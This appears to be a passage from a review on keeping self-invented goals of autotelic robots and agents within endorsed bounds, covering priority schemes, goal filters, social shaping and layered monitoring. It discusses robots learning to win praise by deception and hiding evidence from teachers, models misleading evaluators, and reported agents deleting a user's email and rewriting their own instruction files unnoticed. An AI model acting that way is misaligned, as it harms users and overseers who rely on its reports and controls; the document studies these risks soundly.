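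A robot may also create its own missions because they help with other desires. A robot that has to fetch things, for instance, would benefit from learning to open doors. Baldassarre and colleagues note that this takes powerful algorithms, since the robot has to invent the desire from scratch. The test for alignment also can't be applied to such a mission, because the owner has no purpose corresponding to "doors open" and so there is no set of states to compare with the robot's. She wants her book from the living room, but she hasn't said whether she minds the robot practising on the study door.

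### Negative utility

The framework also allows purposes and needs to have negative utility, which marks outcomes to avoid. For example, a broken glass might have a utility of −1, while sorted fruit has a utility of 1.

Under this definition, the goal set G contains every state whose utility differs from zero, including states with negative utility, so "glass broken" is formally a goal. This does no harm if the robot uses the utility itself as its reward, because breaking a glass then lowers its reward by a point. But Baldassarre and colleagues also mention the common practice of rewarding a robot with 1 whenever it achieves a goal and 0 otherwise. A robot that applied this to an avoidance purpose would learn to break glasses. An autotelic agent needs a further safeguard because it picks its goals from a list, which mustn't include the states it should avoid. The builder has to store these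 states separately and use them only for monitoring and penalties, much as with predicates for side effects.

Other rewards can also offset a penalty of this kind. A robot that sorts the fruit but breaks a glass on the way scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a robot that does nothing. If the robot also gets a small reward for surprises, and breaking the glass was surprising, it scores above 0. Whether negative utility works as a prohibition depends on how the robot combines it with its other rewards.

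### Strict ranking and weighted trade-offs

Baldassarre and colleagues describe two ways of combining desires. In what they call a hard hierarchy, the robot must fully satisfy some desires before others can influence its behaviour. Not hurting people or damaging objects would come before cleaning the house. In a soft compromise, the robot multiplies the utility of each desire by a priority and looks for the best overall result.

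A robot deciding what to practise might have a safety need with a priority of 3, and a tidying mission and a curiosity need with a priority of 1 each. These numbers are invented. A safety value of 1 means nothing is at risk.

| Goal | Safety | Tidying | Curiosity | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Stack wooden blocks | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Stack plastic cups | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
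| Stack drinking glasses | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

With weighted priorities, the robot practises with the drinking glasses, even though safety counts three times as much as anything else. With a strict ranking, it first rules out the glasses because they don't fully satisfy the safety need. It then picks the plastic cups, which offer the most among the remaining goals.

Raising the priority of safety above 4.5 would make the weighted robot choose the cups as well, but this threshold depends on the other desires. If the owner is expecting guests and triples the priority of tidying, safety needs a priority above 8.5 for the robot to still choose the cups. A designer who tested the robot with the original settings would have no warning that the higher priority for tidying had made it choose the glasses again.

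A weighted total can imitate a strict ranking if the safety priority is high enough. When every utility lies between 0 and 1, the other desires can never add more than the sum of their priorities, P. Safety therefore always wins if

w × δ > P

where w is the safety priority and δ is the smallest loss of safety that the designer cares about. In the example P is 2, so a designer who cares about losses as small as 0.01 needs a safety priority above 200. If somebody adds another mission, P rises and the designer has to check the condition again.

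A strict ranking is impractical for a physical robot because almost nothing the robot can do is perfectly safe. If plastic cups have a safety value of 0.999 because one might bounce off the table and hit something, "stay still" is the only goal that fully satisfies the need for safety, and the robot will never move. A usable ranking therefore needs a tolerance, such as a small permitted chance of damage. An autotelic agent repeats its goals so often that its designer should set the tolerance for all of its training rather than for each attempt.

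A strict ranking is also a poor way to manage everyday drives, which a robot should balance using weighted priorities. It suits only the few desires that the robot should never trade away. In the paper's scenario, a robot gains a utility of 1 from being with a smiling person and 1 minus its battery level from being at its charger, so 0.7 when the battery is at 30 per cent. With equal priorities, it would stay with the person until its battery was flat. If energy ranked strictly first, it would stay at the charger until the battery was full and return as soon as it had used a little power. If energy instead has twice the priority of company, the robot sensibly goes to recharge when the battery falls below half.

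Baldassarre and colleagues recommend adapting a robot to new circumstances by changing its priorities rather than its utilities, for example by raising the priority of safety when children or animals are around. This keeps the system simple because the utilities only compare outcomes within a single desire. But whoever can adjust the priorities can also lower the priority of safety. The ranking acts as a hard restriction only if neither users nor the robot itself can move safety from the top.

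### Using a purpose to focus exploration

Some of the same researchers first tested the framework in practice in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025), with a system called Purpose-Directed Open-Ended Learning (POEL). They assume that a user can name a class of tasks in advance, such as "tasks with toys", without knowing which specific tasks she will eventually want. Different classes mostly involve different objects, so the robot can prepare by learning to handle the objects that the named class involves.

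The user says something like "learn to manipulate blue objects", and software converts her speech to text. An object detector lists what is on the table. A small language model then reads the purpose and the list, and picks out the relevant objects. This choice influences the robot's learning in two ways. The arm starts out near a relevant object, and the robot receives extra rewards for dealing with one:

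reward = novelty + proximity + lifting

The three parts of the reward have equal weight. Cartoni and colleagues took the novelty reward from LEXA, the earlier system they built on. Several networks predict what an action will do, and the robot gets more reward the more their predictions differ. The proximity reward is 1 when the gripper is less than 15 centimetres from a relevant object, and the lifting reward is 1 when such an object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height. Both are otherwise 0. The robot also learns to reproduce remembered situations, which it receives as target images.

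The researchers tested POEL on a simulated arm surrounded by two boxes and three cubes, one red, one green and one blue. The purpose was to learn to manipulate either blue or green objects, and the red cube was always a distraction. The researchers wrote both purposes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would handle requests from ordinary users. After training, they gave the arm 24 target images. Six showed postures of the arm, two showed it reaching the green or blue cube, eight showed one of these cubes in a new position, and eight showed one of them in a box.

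The researchers compared POEL with LEXA and with their own version of ALAN, a successor to LEXA that tries to change its environment and starts with its gripper near objects. POEL did significantly better than both at reaching, pushing and placing the cube named in its purpose, but lost some performance on the cube that its purpose left out. Neither LEXA nor ALAN began to learn to put a cube in a box. All three did about equally well on postures, with ALAN slightly behind.

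A stated purpose thus focused the robot's learning, though the evidence is thin, with three training runs per condition and nine for LEXA. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the language model. POEL's robots received a reward for lifting the right cube, which is most of the task of putting it in a box, while the other robots received no similar reward. Cartoni and colleagues point out that POEL also improved at pushing, which was not directly rewarded. But they did not test a robot with the same lifting reward for all three cubes, which would have shown how much the choice of objects contributed. Recognising that a blue cube is a blue object is also easy for a language model. Deciding which objects in a living room are toys would be harder, especially if some were collectibles that look like toys.

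POEL doesn't forbid anything. A robot that is learning about blue objects gets no reward specifically for approaching or lifting the red cube, but it isn't penalized for doing so and can still earn the novelty reward. If the owner says "learn to handle everything except the glass", the language model can only leave the glass off its list. The robot will then have less experience with the glass than with anything else on the table, so its predictions about the glass may well disagree more, which would raise the novelty reward for touching it. This is inferred from the reward; the experiment didn't measure it. To stop the robot from touching the glass, the designer would have to add a penalty that outweighs the novelty reward, or a check that blocks the movement.

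A list of relevant objects doesn't limit what the robot does with them either. Cartoni and colleagues mention packing fruit and piling it on a table, but "tasks with fruit" also includes throwing it at the wall. If the purpose specifies only the objects, a robot that explores them out of curiosity will find both useful and unwanted tasks.

### Written rules for robot tasks

A designer can exclude certain goals by putting a filter between the part of the system that proposes goals and the part that acts on them. The best-known example is AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024. It used language models to find work for a fleet of robots in office buildings. One model described what a robot's camera saw, and another proposed tasks for the robot. A language model then checked each proposal against a written "robot constitution" and rejected those that broke it.

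Some of the constitution's rules are general principles adapted from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, beginning with the rule that a robot may not injure a human being. More specific rules exclude tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The rest describe the robot's physical limits, such as having only one arm. The specific rules are easier to apply, since a model can usually tell whether a task involves a knife but has to guess whether it might injure someone.

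AutoRT collected about 77,000 trials over seven months. Its purpose was to gather training data, so the robots weren't autotelic agents practising goals for their own improvement. Google DeepMind also used safeguards besides the constitution. The robots stopped automatically if the force on their joints became too great, and a human supervisor kept them in sight and had a switch to turn them off. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how safe the robots would have been with only the written rules.

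*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), later work from Google DeepMind, introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests how well models judge such cases and draws partly on hospital injury reports. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that a robot can foresee only by understanding what things are and how people use them, such as harm from putting bleach in a drinking glass. The researchers also had models write constitutions from examples and then amend the rules to handle exceptions. With the best of these constitutions, a model's judgments matched the benchmark's labels 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or with none.

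Suppose a self-directed agent's goals pass through a filter with this accuracy, which is right about 84 per cent of acceptable goals and 84 per cent of unacceptable ones. An LMA3 agent produces about 9,000 goals. If 1 per cent of them are unacceptable, the filter rejects 76 of these 90 and lets 14 through. It also rejects more than 1,400 acceptable goals. Real performance could be better, since benchmarks concentrate on difficult cases and most of an agent's goals are mundane. Models have also improved since early 2025. But 14 unacceptable goals are enough to cause harm if the agent practises them repeatedly.

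An agent that writes its own goals, as LMA3 does, would also submit the same outcome to the filter many times in different words. If a filter misses an unacceptable outcome in 5 per cent of wordings, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 wordings gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule. A better filter would store the goals it has rejected and compare each new goal with them by meaning.

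### What a filter on stated goals misses

Even a filter that judged every sentence perfectly would miss side effects and faulty achievement functions, among other problems. It would also miss goals that the agent trains on through hindsight relabelling, unless the designer has it check those too.

A goal may be fine to achieve but not to practise. "Carry the full glass to the table" would pass any reasonable constitution, but a robot that is just starting to learn might fail half the time, spilling or dropping 500 glasses in 1,000 attempts. The filter would have to consider how well the robot can currently perform a task, as well as what happens if it succeeds. The robot could use its own estimate of its success rate for this, and practise with an empty plastic cup until that estimate is high enough. This rule would be the reverse of sampling by intermediate difficulty, which selects goals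 at which the agent still often fails.

A goal that is acceptable once can become a problem when repeated. A robot may open the fridge once without bothering anyone, but if its intrinsic motivation favors opening fridge doors, it may do so several hundred times in a night. A filter that judges one goal at a time would accept every repetition, so the designer needs to limit how often the robot may pursue a goal.

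Goals that are acceptable separately can also be dangerous together. A robot in a child's bedroom might set itself the goals of opening the window, pushing a chair against the wall below it and putting a favourite toy on the sill. None of these breaks a rule about sharp objects or living things. But the room doesn't reset between episodes, so the changes accumulate, and a toddler can then climb out. A filter could catch this if it compared the state each goal would lead to with the list of states to avoid, rather than checking the goal alone. The framework's negative utilities would suit this check because they apply to states of the world, no matter which goals produced them. The robot's desire space must then include a dimension for whether a child could reach the window.

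Circumstances may also change after the filter has approved a goal. "Push the chair to the window" is safe when the robot proposes it but unsafe twenty seconds later, when a child has sat down in the chair's path. Checking again during the movement solves this, but the check has to keep up with the robot, and a large language model may be too slow. AutoRT covered this gap with a force limit and a human supervisor, neither of which required knowledge of the robot's goal.

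Finally, an exploring robot often acts without a stated goal. POEL's arm spends part of its time seeking situations that its networks can't predict, and HuGE's robot acts at random once it has reached its chosen starting point. During these periods, a filter has no sentence to check. Limits on exploration therefore have to apply to the movements themselves, for instance by capping speed and force or keeping the arm out of certain areas. Such limits are crude because they would stop a robot from reaching for a glass whether its goal was to throw it or wash it.

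## Whether social shaping can keep invented goals within endorsed bounds

A speed cap or a goal filter limits what a robot does without changing what it tends to aim for. Teaching is supposed to change those aims, so a well-taught robot should seldom invent a goal that a filter would have to stop. The endorsed bounds are the goals that the people responsible for the robot would accept. Teaching might influence the robot's goals without keeping them inside those bounds, or it might keep them inside at first but not as the robot becomes more capable.

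### Influence, confinement and durability

Let B be the endorsed bounds and Dₜ the distribution from which an agent draws its goals at time *t*. The table separates three claims people can make for teaching.

| Claim | In symbols | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Dₜ with teaching differs from Dₜ without it | A comparison between taught and untaught agents |
| Confinement | Dₜ(z) = 0 for every goal z outside B | No unendorsed choices, in a setting where such goals are possible and tempting |
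| Durability | The same, at every later *t* | Further tests after the agent has gained skills and the teacher has left |

There is good evidence that social shaping can influence the goals agents set themselves. Eleven example descriptions changed the kinds of goals LMA3 set itself, and GANGSTR learned to build tall stacks after receiving suggestions in 0.2 per cent of its episodes. Sigaud and colleagues also claim only influence when they compare agents to children, saying that adults can influence a child's behaviour but can't fully control it.

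Confinement is much harder to establish because a good average isn't enough. If an agent chooses *n* goals and all of them are acceptable, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of unacceptable choices is below about 3/n. After a million acceptable choices, the rate could still be about three in a million, or about 30 unacceptable choices in the next ten million. Even this bound assumes that the agent and its surroundings stay the same. The test also has to give the agent the chance to choose an unacceptable goal, which the block-moving experiments didn't do because every arrangement of the blocks was acceptable.

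A clean record is even weaker evidence that social shaping will keep working as an agent gains new abilities. A robot that can't reach the vase on the top shelf won't break it, however badly its owner has taught it. The first real test of her teaching comes when the robot learns to drag a chair to the shelf and climb on it.

### The argument from child-rearing

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that people already know how to deal with a version of this problem. People's goals often conflict, and people are poor at recognising them, which complicates the usual proposal that machines learn human goals and help people achieve them. Gopnik, for example, would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but finds the scrolling hard to resist. She also thinks that a truly intelligent system would have to change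 its goals when the world changes.

Parents, grandparents and teachers have always had to raise intelligent beings who will choose their own goals. They pass on the values and discoveries of earlier generations, and they give children a protected place to experiment and invent goals that suit new circumstances. Gopnik observes that this has largely served the human community, "at least, so far".

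This is a good argument for guided play, but it doesn't establish that guided play keeps goals within endorsed bounds. Gopnik says that children share their caregivers' values but "can also change and even reject" them, which she thinks helps make human culture adaptable. Parents may have succeeded in raising a daughter who rejects their view of a good life, but the standard in the table would count her rejection as a breach. An owner might welcome a robot that revises her ideas about how to load a dishwasher, but not her ideas about throwing glasses.

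The protected environment in Gopnik's account is closer to confinement. A parent who puts up a stair gate doesn't need to change what the toddler wants. But the gate limits outcomes rather than goals, and it works only while the child is too small to open it.

It is also unclear how much of a child's character parents can choose. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Myth* that identical twins raised apart resemble each other in personality about as much as those raised together. It concludes that the environment parents create explains little of the difference between individuals. That finding concerns personality rather than values and comes mostly from comparing fairly ordinary homes, so it doesn't show that children would turn out the same without any upbringing. But it is a reason not to expect careful parenting to produce a particular kind of person.

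### Upbringing needs something to work on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, attacked arguments of this kind in the 2008 blog post "Detached Lever Fallacy". The title refers to a science-fiction story in which a captain removes a lever from an alien ship and expects it to work on his own. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to raise an AI in a loving family make the same mistake with upbringing, which works on children because evolution has given them the machinery to respond to it.

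Responding to the environment usually takes more machinery than not responding. An animal that grows a thick coat only in winter needs everything an animal with a permanent coat needs, plus a way to detect the cold. By the same reasoning, an AI that becomes kind only if people treat it kindly would be harder to design than one that is kind regardless. Yudkowsky adds that an AI whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips would still have that aim after a loving childhood.

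Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, quotes this argument with approval in *Two paths forward* (last revised January 2026). He points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human families from birth, and that this has often ended in serious injury.

Gopnik has a reasonable reply, because she never says that upbringing works alone. She credits both children and caregivers with sophisticated abilities, including an understanding of other minds. Teachable autotelic agents also have mechanisms for responding to teaching. IMAGINE, for example, was designed to turn descriptions into goals.

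However, IMAGINE responds to much less in a partner's speech than a child does. It learns what the partner's words refer to, but nothing in it depends on why the partner spoke. It gains the same goal from "you grasp the glass" whether the partner is delighted or horrified, a difference a child would probably notice.

Yudkowsky's argument is harder to apply to language models. His post imagines programmers who would have to write every humanlike response by hand, but language models pick up many of these responses from human text. Kind or strict treatment may therefore affect them in ways it wouldn't affect a paperclip maximiser. However, a model can produce a remorseful reply without changing its later behaviour. The small agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, for example, followed its users' feedback in the next run but soon lost it.

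In the online exchange *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the writer Scott Alexander asks whether evolution disposes children to internalize reward and punishment as moral lessons, while a mind without that disposition would merely comply. He also asks whether researchers could find out which designs and training data lead to each result. Yudkowsky broadly accepts the diagnosis but says that several other things would go wrong too. In his view, an AI that matched human children in one respect, or even three, still wouldn't turn out as a child does. This is a prediction about future systems, and Alexander's question at least suggests how to start testing it.

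### Building in the instincts

Byrnes describes two ways to get an AI with good motives. Designers could decide what the AI should want and try to install that directly. Or they could work out which inborn drives underlie human compassion and morality, build similar drives into the AI, and then give it suitable experience. He summarises the latter as

innate social instincts + life experience = an AI with prosocial goals and values

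For an autotelic agent, this would mean changing the intrinsic motivation itself. A robot driven only by learning progress has no motive to avoid upsetting its owner. If it had something like sympathy, her distress at a broken glass could affect which goals it chooses, including goals she has never mentioned.

Designers could also leave out some human drives. Byrnes would rather not copy teenage rebellion, the lust for power or the enjoyment of other people's misfortune. He thinks at least some of these use different brain circuits from compassion. However, he expects side effects from removing them and suspects that other good and bad instincts may be inseparable.

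Nobody yet knows how to write such instincts as a program. Byrnes also warns that an AI built this way would differ from any human, since its copy of the instincts would be imperfect and it wouldn't grow up in a human body. Its designers couldn't simply point to decent people as evidence that it would behave decently. They would need to understand how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and Byrnes says no textbook explains this yet.

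He thinks upbringing has some effect. People from very different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life, and an AI might act irreversibly, or modify itself, while its early lessons still influence it. But he expects an AI that keeps learning to settle eventually on whatever suits its drives and the real world. He compares it to a grown child who moves to a distant city and finds that other habits fit better. If he is right, the outcome depends mainly on the drives, and teaching is least reliable in the long run, when people most want it to last.

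### Teaching changes the goals but not the drive

One objection to all the methods that teach goals is that an agent seeking learning progress will keep doing so whatever people teach it, because teaching only changes where the agent looks for that progress.

Suppose an owner interests her robot in stacking plastic cups. After a few thousand attempts, it almost never drops one, so its learning progress is close to zero and cups no longer attract it. Its skill carries over to drinking glasses, but it still has room to improve with them. Because the teaching succeeded, the robot's drive for learning progress now pushes it towards stacking glasses, which its owner would not accept.

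In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish what the designer hopes for (the ideal objective) from the pressure that actually drives the search (the explicit incentive). If the system produces learning agents, those agents also acquire incentives of their own. For example, evolution's explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, and it produced people who enjoy food because eating helped their ancestors survive, but who may now eat until it harms them. In an autotelic robot, the ideal objective is useful and acceptable behaviour, the explicit incentive may be learning progress, and the goals the robot comes to favour need not match either.

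The owner could give the robot more acceptable things to learn. It could keep improving at card houses, drawing and chess almost indefinitely, so with enough such activities it might never turn to the glasses. This would help, but it remains a soft preference because the other activities only compete with the glasses and don't rule them out. In OMNI, the agent could likewise have returned to discouraged tasks once it stopped improving at the interesting ones.

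A designer could instead change the drive by adding social instincts or by hardwiring a need, as Baldassarre and colleagues propose. This answers the objection more directly, but much of the protection would then come from the designer's choice of drive rather than from teaching.

### Control and creativity

Limits tight enough to be safe might also prevent an agent from inventing anything useful. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary societies that want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to kill people. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other, and progress nearly stops. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this tension basic to open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a fixed target.

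Ecoffet and colleagues draw mixed evidence from nature. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has produced. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, the toads had no effect on it and did great ecological damage. The outcomes may have differed because the fox breeders inspected each generation and chose which animals would reproduce, whereas nobody could recall the toads. If so, the comparison favours continued selection over a single early intervention. This is only an analogy, though, and Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations.

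Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether tight control is desirable. Humans can use birth control, and can value justice or art over having as many children as possible. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth comes from people going beyond what evolution selected them for. An agent that could never depart from its original incentives might be unable to correct a bad one. But an agent with that freedom could also abandon good incentives, and the human example doesn't show which to expect from a machine.

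In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) say that open-ended systems face an unavoidable trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They don't derive this claim, and a faster way to test goals in simulation could plausibly improve all three. But the trade-off is believable as a description of current practice. An owner who approves each goal before her robot practises it will have a safer robot that learns more slowly.

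Their definition of open-endedness comes from Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Suppose an observer stops updating her expectations at time *t*. The system is novel if, for any later product A at time *t*′, there is a still later one, at *t*\*, that she would predict less well:

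E[ L(Mₜ, Aₜ′) ] < E[ L(Mₜ, Aₜ\*) ]

Here Mₜ is what the observer knew at time *t*, and L measures how wrong her predictions are. The system is learnable if watching it for longer improves her predictions.

Sheth and colleagues conclude that such systems are inherently unpredictable, which makes harm hard to anticipate. This is a fair concern, but an agent can in principle keep inventing new things within the endorsed bounds, just as someone can go on naming new even numbers forever without naming an odd one. A robot could keep inventing card houses that nobody expected, all of them harmless. In practice, keeping an agent within bounds conflicts with its creativity when nobody can write a test that recognises every harmful invention and lets the useful ones through.

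Fixing the goal space in advance avoids the need for such a test but gives up open-endedness. DECSTR, for example, had no new goals to discover once it had found all 35 possible ones.

Hughes and colleagues suggest treating open-ended search as an unusually aggressive form of exploration. Designers might then borrow two methods from ordinary reinforcement learning: safe exploration, which keeps an agent away from dangerous states while it learns, and penalties for large effects on the surroundings. Sheth and colleagues likewise propose keeping an agent close to known safe behaviour. A robot that has safely stacked plastic cups might move on to metal ones before trying glass. But closeness depends on what is measured. A wine glass is close to a plastic goblet in shape, and only a measure that includes fragility would distinguish them.

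### Harmful steps towards harmless goals

An agent may also do harm while pursuing a goal that everyone accepts. The paperclip maximiser is the extreme case, in which a machine with the harmless goal of making paperclips takes everything it could make them from. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the example as illustrative rather than realistic. A household robot could do something similar on a small scale. If its owner asks for a book from a locked study, the robot might get better at forcing locks in order to fetch it.

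If the agent states its intermediate goals, a designer can check those too. In GANGSTR, someone could delete an unwanted arrangement of blocks from the agent's map so that no planned route would pass through it.

Merely discouraging the arrangement might not work, because the forbidden route may be the most reliable one. If each move succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a two-move route through the forbidden arrangement succeeds 81 per cent of the time, and a four-move detour only 66 per cent. GANGSTR, which favours the most reliable route in tests, would take the forbidden one.

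Many agents have no such map. A neural policy that turns observations into movements may push a chair aside on its way to the window without representing "chair aside" as a goal, so a check on stated subgoals would find nothing. The designer would then have to monitor the states the robot passes through, and it is hard to say in advance which ones are bad.

### Skills that serve other goals

A robot that learns to throw a ball has learned most of what it needs to throw a glass. This transfer is a result of learning well. Sigaud and colleagues want agents to apply old skills to new problems in a few attempts, as children do, and describe simple skills as stepping stones to harder ones.

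Experiments confirm that agents can still learn to achieve goals they are kept from setting for themselves. IMAGINE's agents could achieve goals that a filter had blocked, and OMNI's agents learned tasks that a language model had discouraged. Both experiments used game worlds, and the goals left out were closely related to those that remained.

A defender of teaching can rightly reply that a harmful skill does no harm if the robot never chooses to use it, just as most adults could throw a glass across the kitchen and don't. But safety then depends entirely on how the robot chooses its goals. If its sampling rule shifts, or a malicious visitor suggests a harmful goal, the robot already has the skill and won't need thousands of clumsy attempts during which somebody might notice and stop it.

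Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark that would measure this problem. The designer gives an algorithm two lists of tasks, and it succeeds if it masters everything on the first without ever finding a good solution to anything on the second. They suggested testing it on a system that evolves images to resemble many kinds of object, where related kinds might help the search find the images it should and avoid those it shouldn't. The same test would suit autotelic agents, with "throw the ball" on the first list and "throw the glass" on the second. It might also show that some pairs of skills can't be separated, so the owner would have to choose both or neither.

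### Learning to influence the teacher

An agent rewarded for a teacher's approval can win that approval without doing what she wants. Suppose a robot's reward includes its owner's praise for a tidy living room. The robot can put the toys in their box or push them under the sofa, and pushing is quicker. It might also discover that she praises it more readily when she is in a hurry. Ordinary reward learning reinforces whatever came before the praise, so none of this requires an intention to deceive.

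Sheth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues as evidence that language models can learn to mislead their human evaluators with persuasive but wrong answers. Experiments with autotelic agents mostly can't reveal anything similar because the agents' partners are scripts. The script in GANGSTR's experiments, for example, reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation, so the agent can't hide them from it.

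One remedy is to keep approval out of the reward, as HuGE does, so that the robot gets no direct reward for flattering or fooling the teacher. This protection is weaker against an agent that can plan over many episodes. If the teacher's disapproval would stop it from pursuing a goal it currently favours, hiding the evidence from the teacher would help it continue.

Open-ended systems can also influence people more subtly, without scheming. Sheth and colleagues worry that people's values may gradually adapt to what these systems produce. An owner who has lived with a robot for a year may accept breakages that would have shocked her in the first week. The bounds she endorses have then shifted to fit the robot, so anyone who measured confinement by her current opinion would conclude that the robot stays well within them.

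She could guard against this by recording her early judgements and comparing them with later ones, or by asking somebody who hasn't lived with the robot. But she may change her mind without being manipulated, for example because she has learned that the robot is more careful than she feared. Gopnik would expect good caregivers to learn from those they raise, and she couldn't tell from her record which opinions had changed for good reasons.

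### More goals than people can review

People don't have more attention to give when an agent invents more goals. Ecoffet and colleagues warned in 2020 that relying on people to guide an open-ended search could make it too expensive to run.

Byrnes imagines a future AI that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain and could therefore gain 20 years of experience in about a week. If its upbringing also required 3,000 hours of live conversation with people, those conversations would take 125 days without a break. Ten copies, each talking to a different person, could reduce this to under two weeks if their lessons could be merged. Byrnes fears that teams willing to skip the conversations would overtake teams that insisted on them. He suggests that such an AI might learn mostly by watching videos of people, which it could do at high speed.

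For present agents, random sampling is a better way to check goals than it may seem. An owner who reads 300 random goals and finds none objectionable can estimate that at most 1 per cent of the whole list is unacceptable, whether it contains 9,000 goals or nine million. Her work doesn't grow with the list, but she could have missed 90 bad goals in the shorter list and 90,000 in the longer one.

Finding those goals takes another approach. Sheth and colleagues recommend layers of oversight, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more capable or more expensive supervisor. Suppose an agent has 100,000 goals, of which 1 per cent are unacceptable, and the monitor flags 90 per cent of the bad goals and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the good ones. A person would have to read 5,850 goals, which would take about eight hours at five seconds each, compared with 139 hours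 for the full list. But the monitor would miss 100 bad goals. With ten times as many goals, the reading would take 81 hours and the monitor would miss 1,000 bad ones.

Layers save a lot of effort but don't remove the problem. A better monitor would help more than a more diligent owner, because the owner never sees most of the missed goals. Sheth and colleagues also suggest monitors that learn alongside the agent. These could keep up with new kinds of goals, but somebody would have to check that the monitor's standards hadn't drifted.

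### When teachers disagree

The bounds discussed so far are those that a single owner endorses. Gopnik points out that children have many caregivers, including grandparents, siblings, teachers and unrelated adults. A household robot would also have several, and they might disagree. One parent might want it to practise with the good plates so that it can serve dinner, while the other might not want it to touch them.

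The safest rule is to accept only the goals that everybody accepts. If each person objects to 10 per cent of goals, and their objections are unrelated, four people would leave the robot 66 per cent of its goals and ten people would leave it 35 per cent. The loss would usually be smaller because real objections overlap. Nearly everyone would object to breaking glass, for example. If one person's approval were enough, four people with unrelated objections would let through 99.99 per cent of goals, including nearly all those that any of them wanted to prevent.

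Vetoes work better for preventing serious harms than for settling matters of taste. A teenager who forbids the robot to practise vacuuming near her room may just want to sleep. The household would have to decide whose objections count for which goals. That is a decision about authority within the family, which the robot can't settle by getting better at inferring what people want from demonstrations or feedback.

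The robot might also learn rules that hold only in some places. Sigaud and colleagues expect agents in human societies to need skills specific to regions and social groups, and they see teaching as the only way to acquire them. That supports local teaching over a single universal list of rules, but a goal that is acceptable in the house where the robot learned it may be offensive in another.

Little of the evidence on learning from many people applies here. The people who guided HuGE's kitchen robot were answering a factual question about distance to a target, so when they disagreed, at least one of them was wrong. Two parents who disagree about the good plates may both be right about what they want, and averaging their answers would give the robot a rule that neither had endorsed.

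### Limits that lapse

A restriction that works today can fail because the agent has changed, because its surroundings have changed, or because the restriction has disappeared. Sheth and colleagues express this as a problem of certification. Let h(A) be the harm that some future product A would do. The risk, as an observer estimates it at time *t*, is

Rₜ(A) = E[ h(A) | Mₜ ]

An evaluator accepts a product if its estimated risk is at most a threshold ε. Certification fails when an earlier product meets the threshold but a later one exceeds it, so approving a robot's first thousand goals doesn't ensure that the goals it invents next year will meet the threshold too.

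In their formula, both estimates use what the observer knows at time *t*, so she could in principle already see that the later product is too risky. It is worse if she rates both as safe because she hasn't imagined what the later one will do. Someone who tested a robot before it learned to climb might never have considered that it could reach the top shelf. She would have had to test the robot again, because calculating more carefully wouldn't have revealed the risk.

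The causes can be ordinary, as in two incidents that Sheth and colleagues describe in the 2026 version of their paper. Both involve OpenClaw, a popular language-model agent. In one, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails from her inbox. She couldn't stop it remotely. In the other, an agent set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own SOUL.md, the same kind of file that gave Eko its persona. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

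These are second-hand reports of single cases, so we can't tell from them how often such things happen. Nor do they show an agent rejecting what people had taught it. The inbox agent accidentally lost a written instruction. That makes the failure easier to prevent, because the software can store restrictions where the agent can't condense or edit them, and check each action against them. But this doesn't protect a lesson that exists only as a tendency in the agent's learned behaviour, such as the exceptions that Tinker and colleagues' robots learned and then lost as they picked up the general pattern.

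Sheth and colleagues propose to keep teaching and testing the system for as long as it keeps changing, with benchmarks that become harder as it improves. They also suggest a novelty budget, which would limit how far each new thing the system produces may differ from the last. Under this limit, a robot could learn to climb only after its owner had seen what it did with a footstool. This would give people time to extend the bounds before the robot reached them, but the robot would learn more slowly. Its owner would also have to keep supervising it to make the shaping last, which would reduce the main benefit of a robot that can learn on its own.
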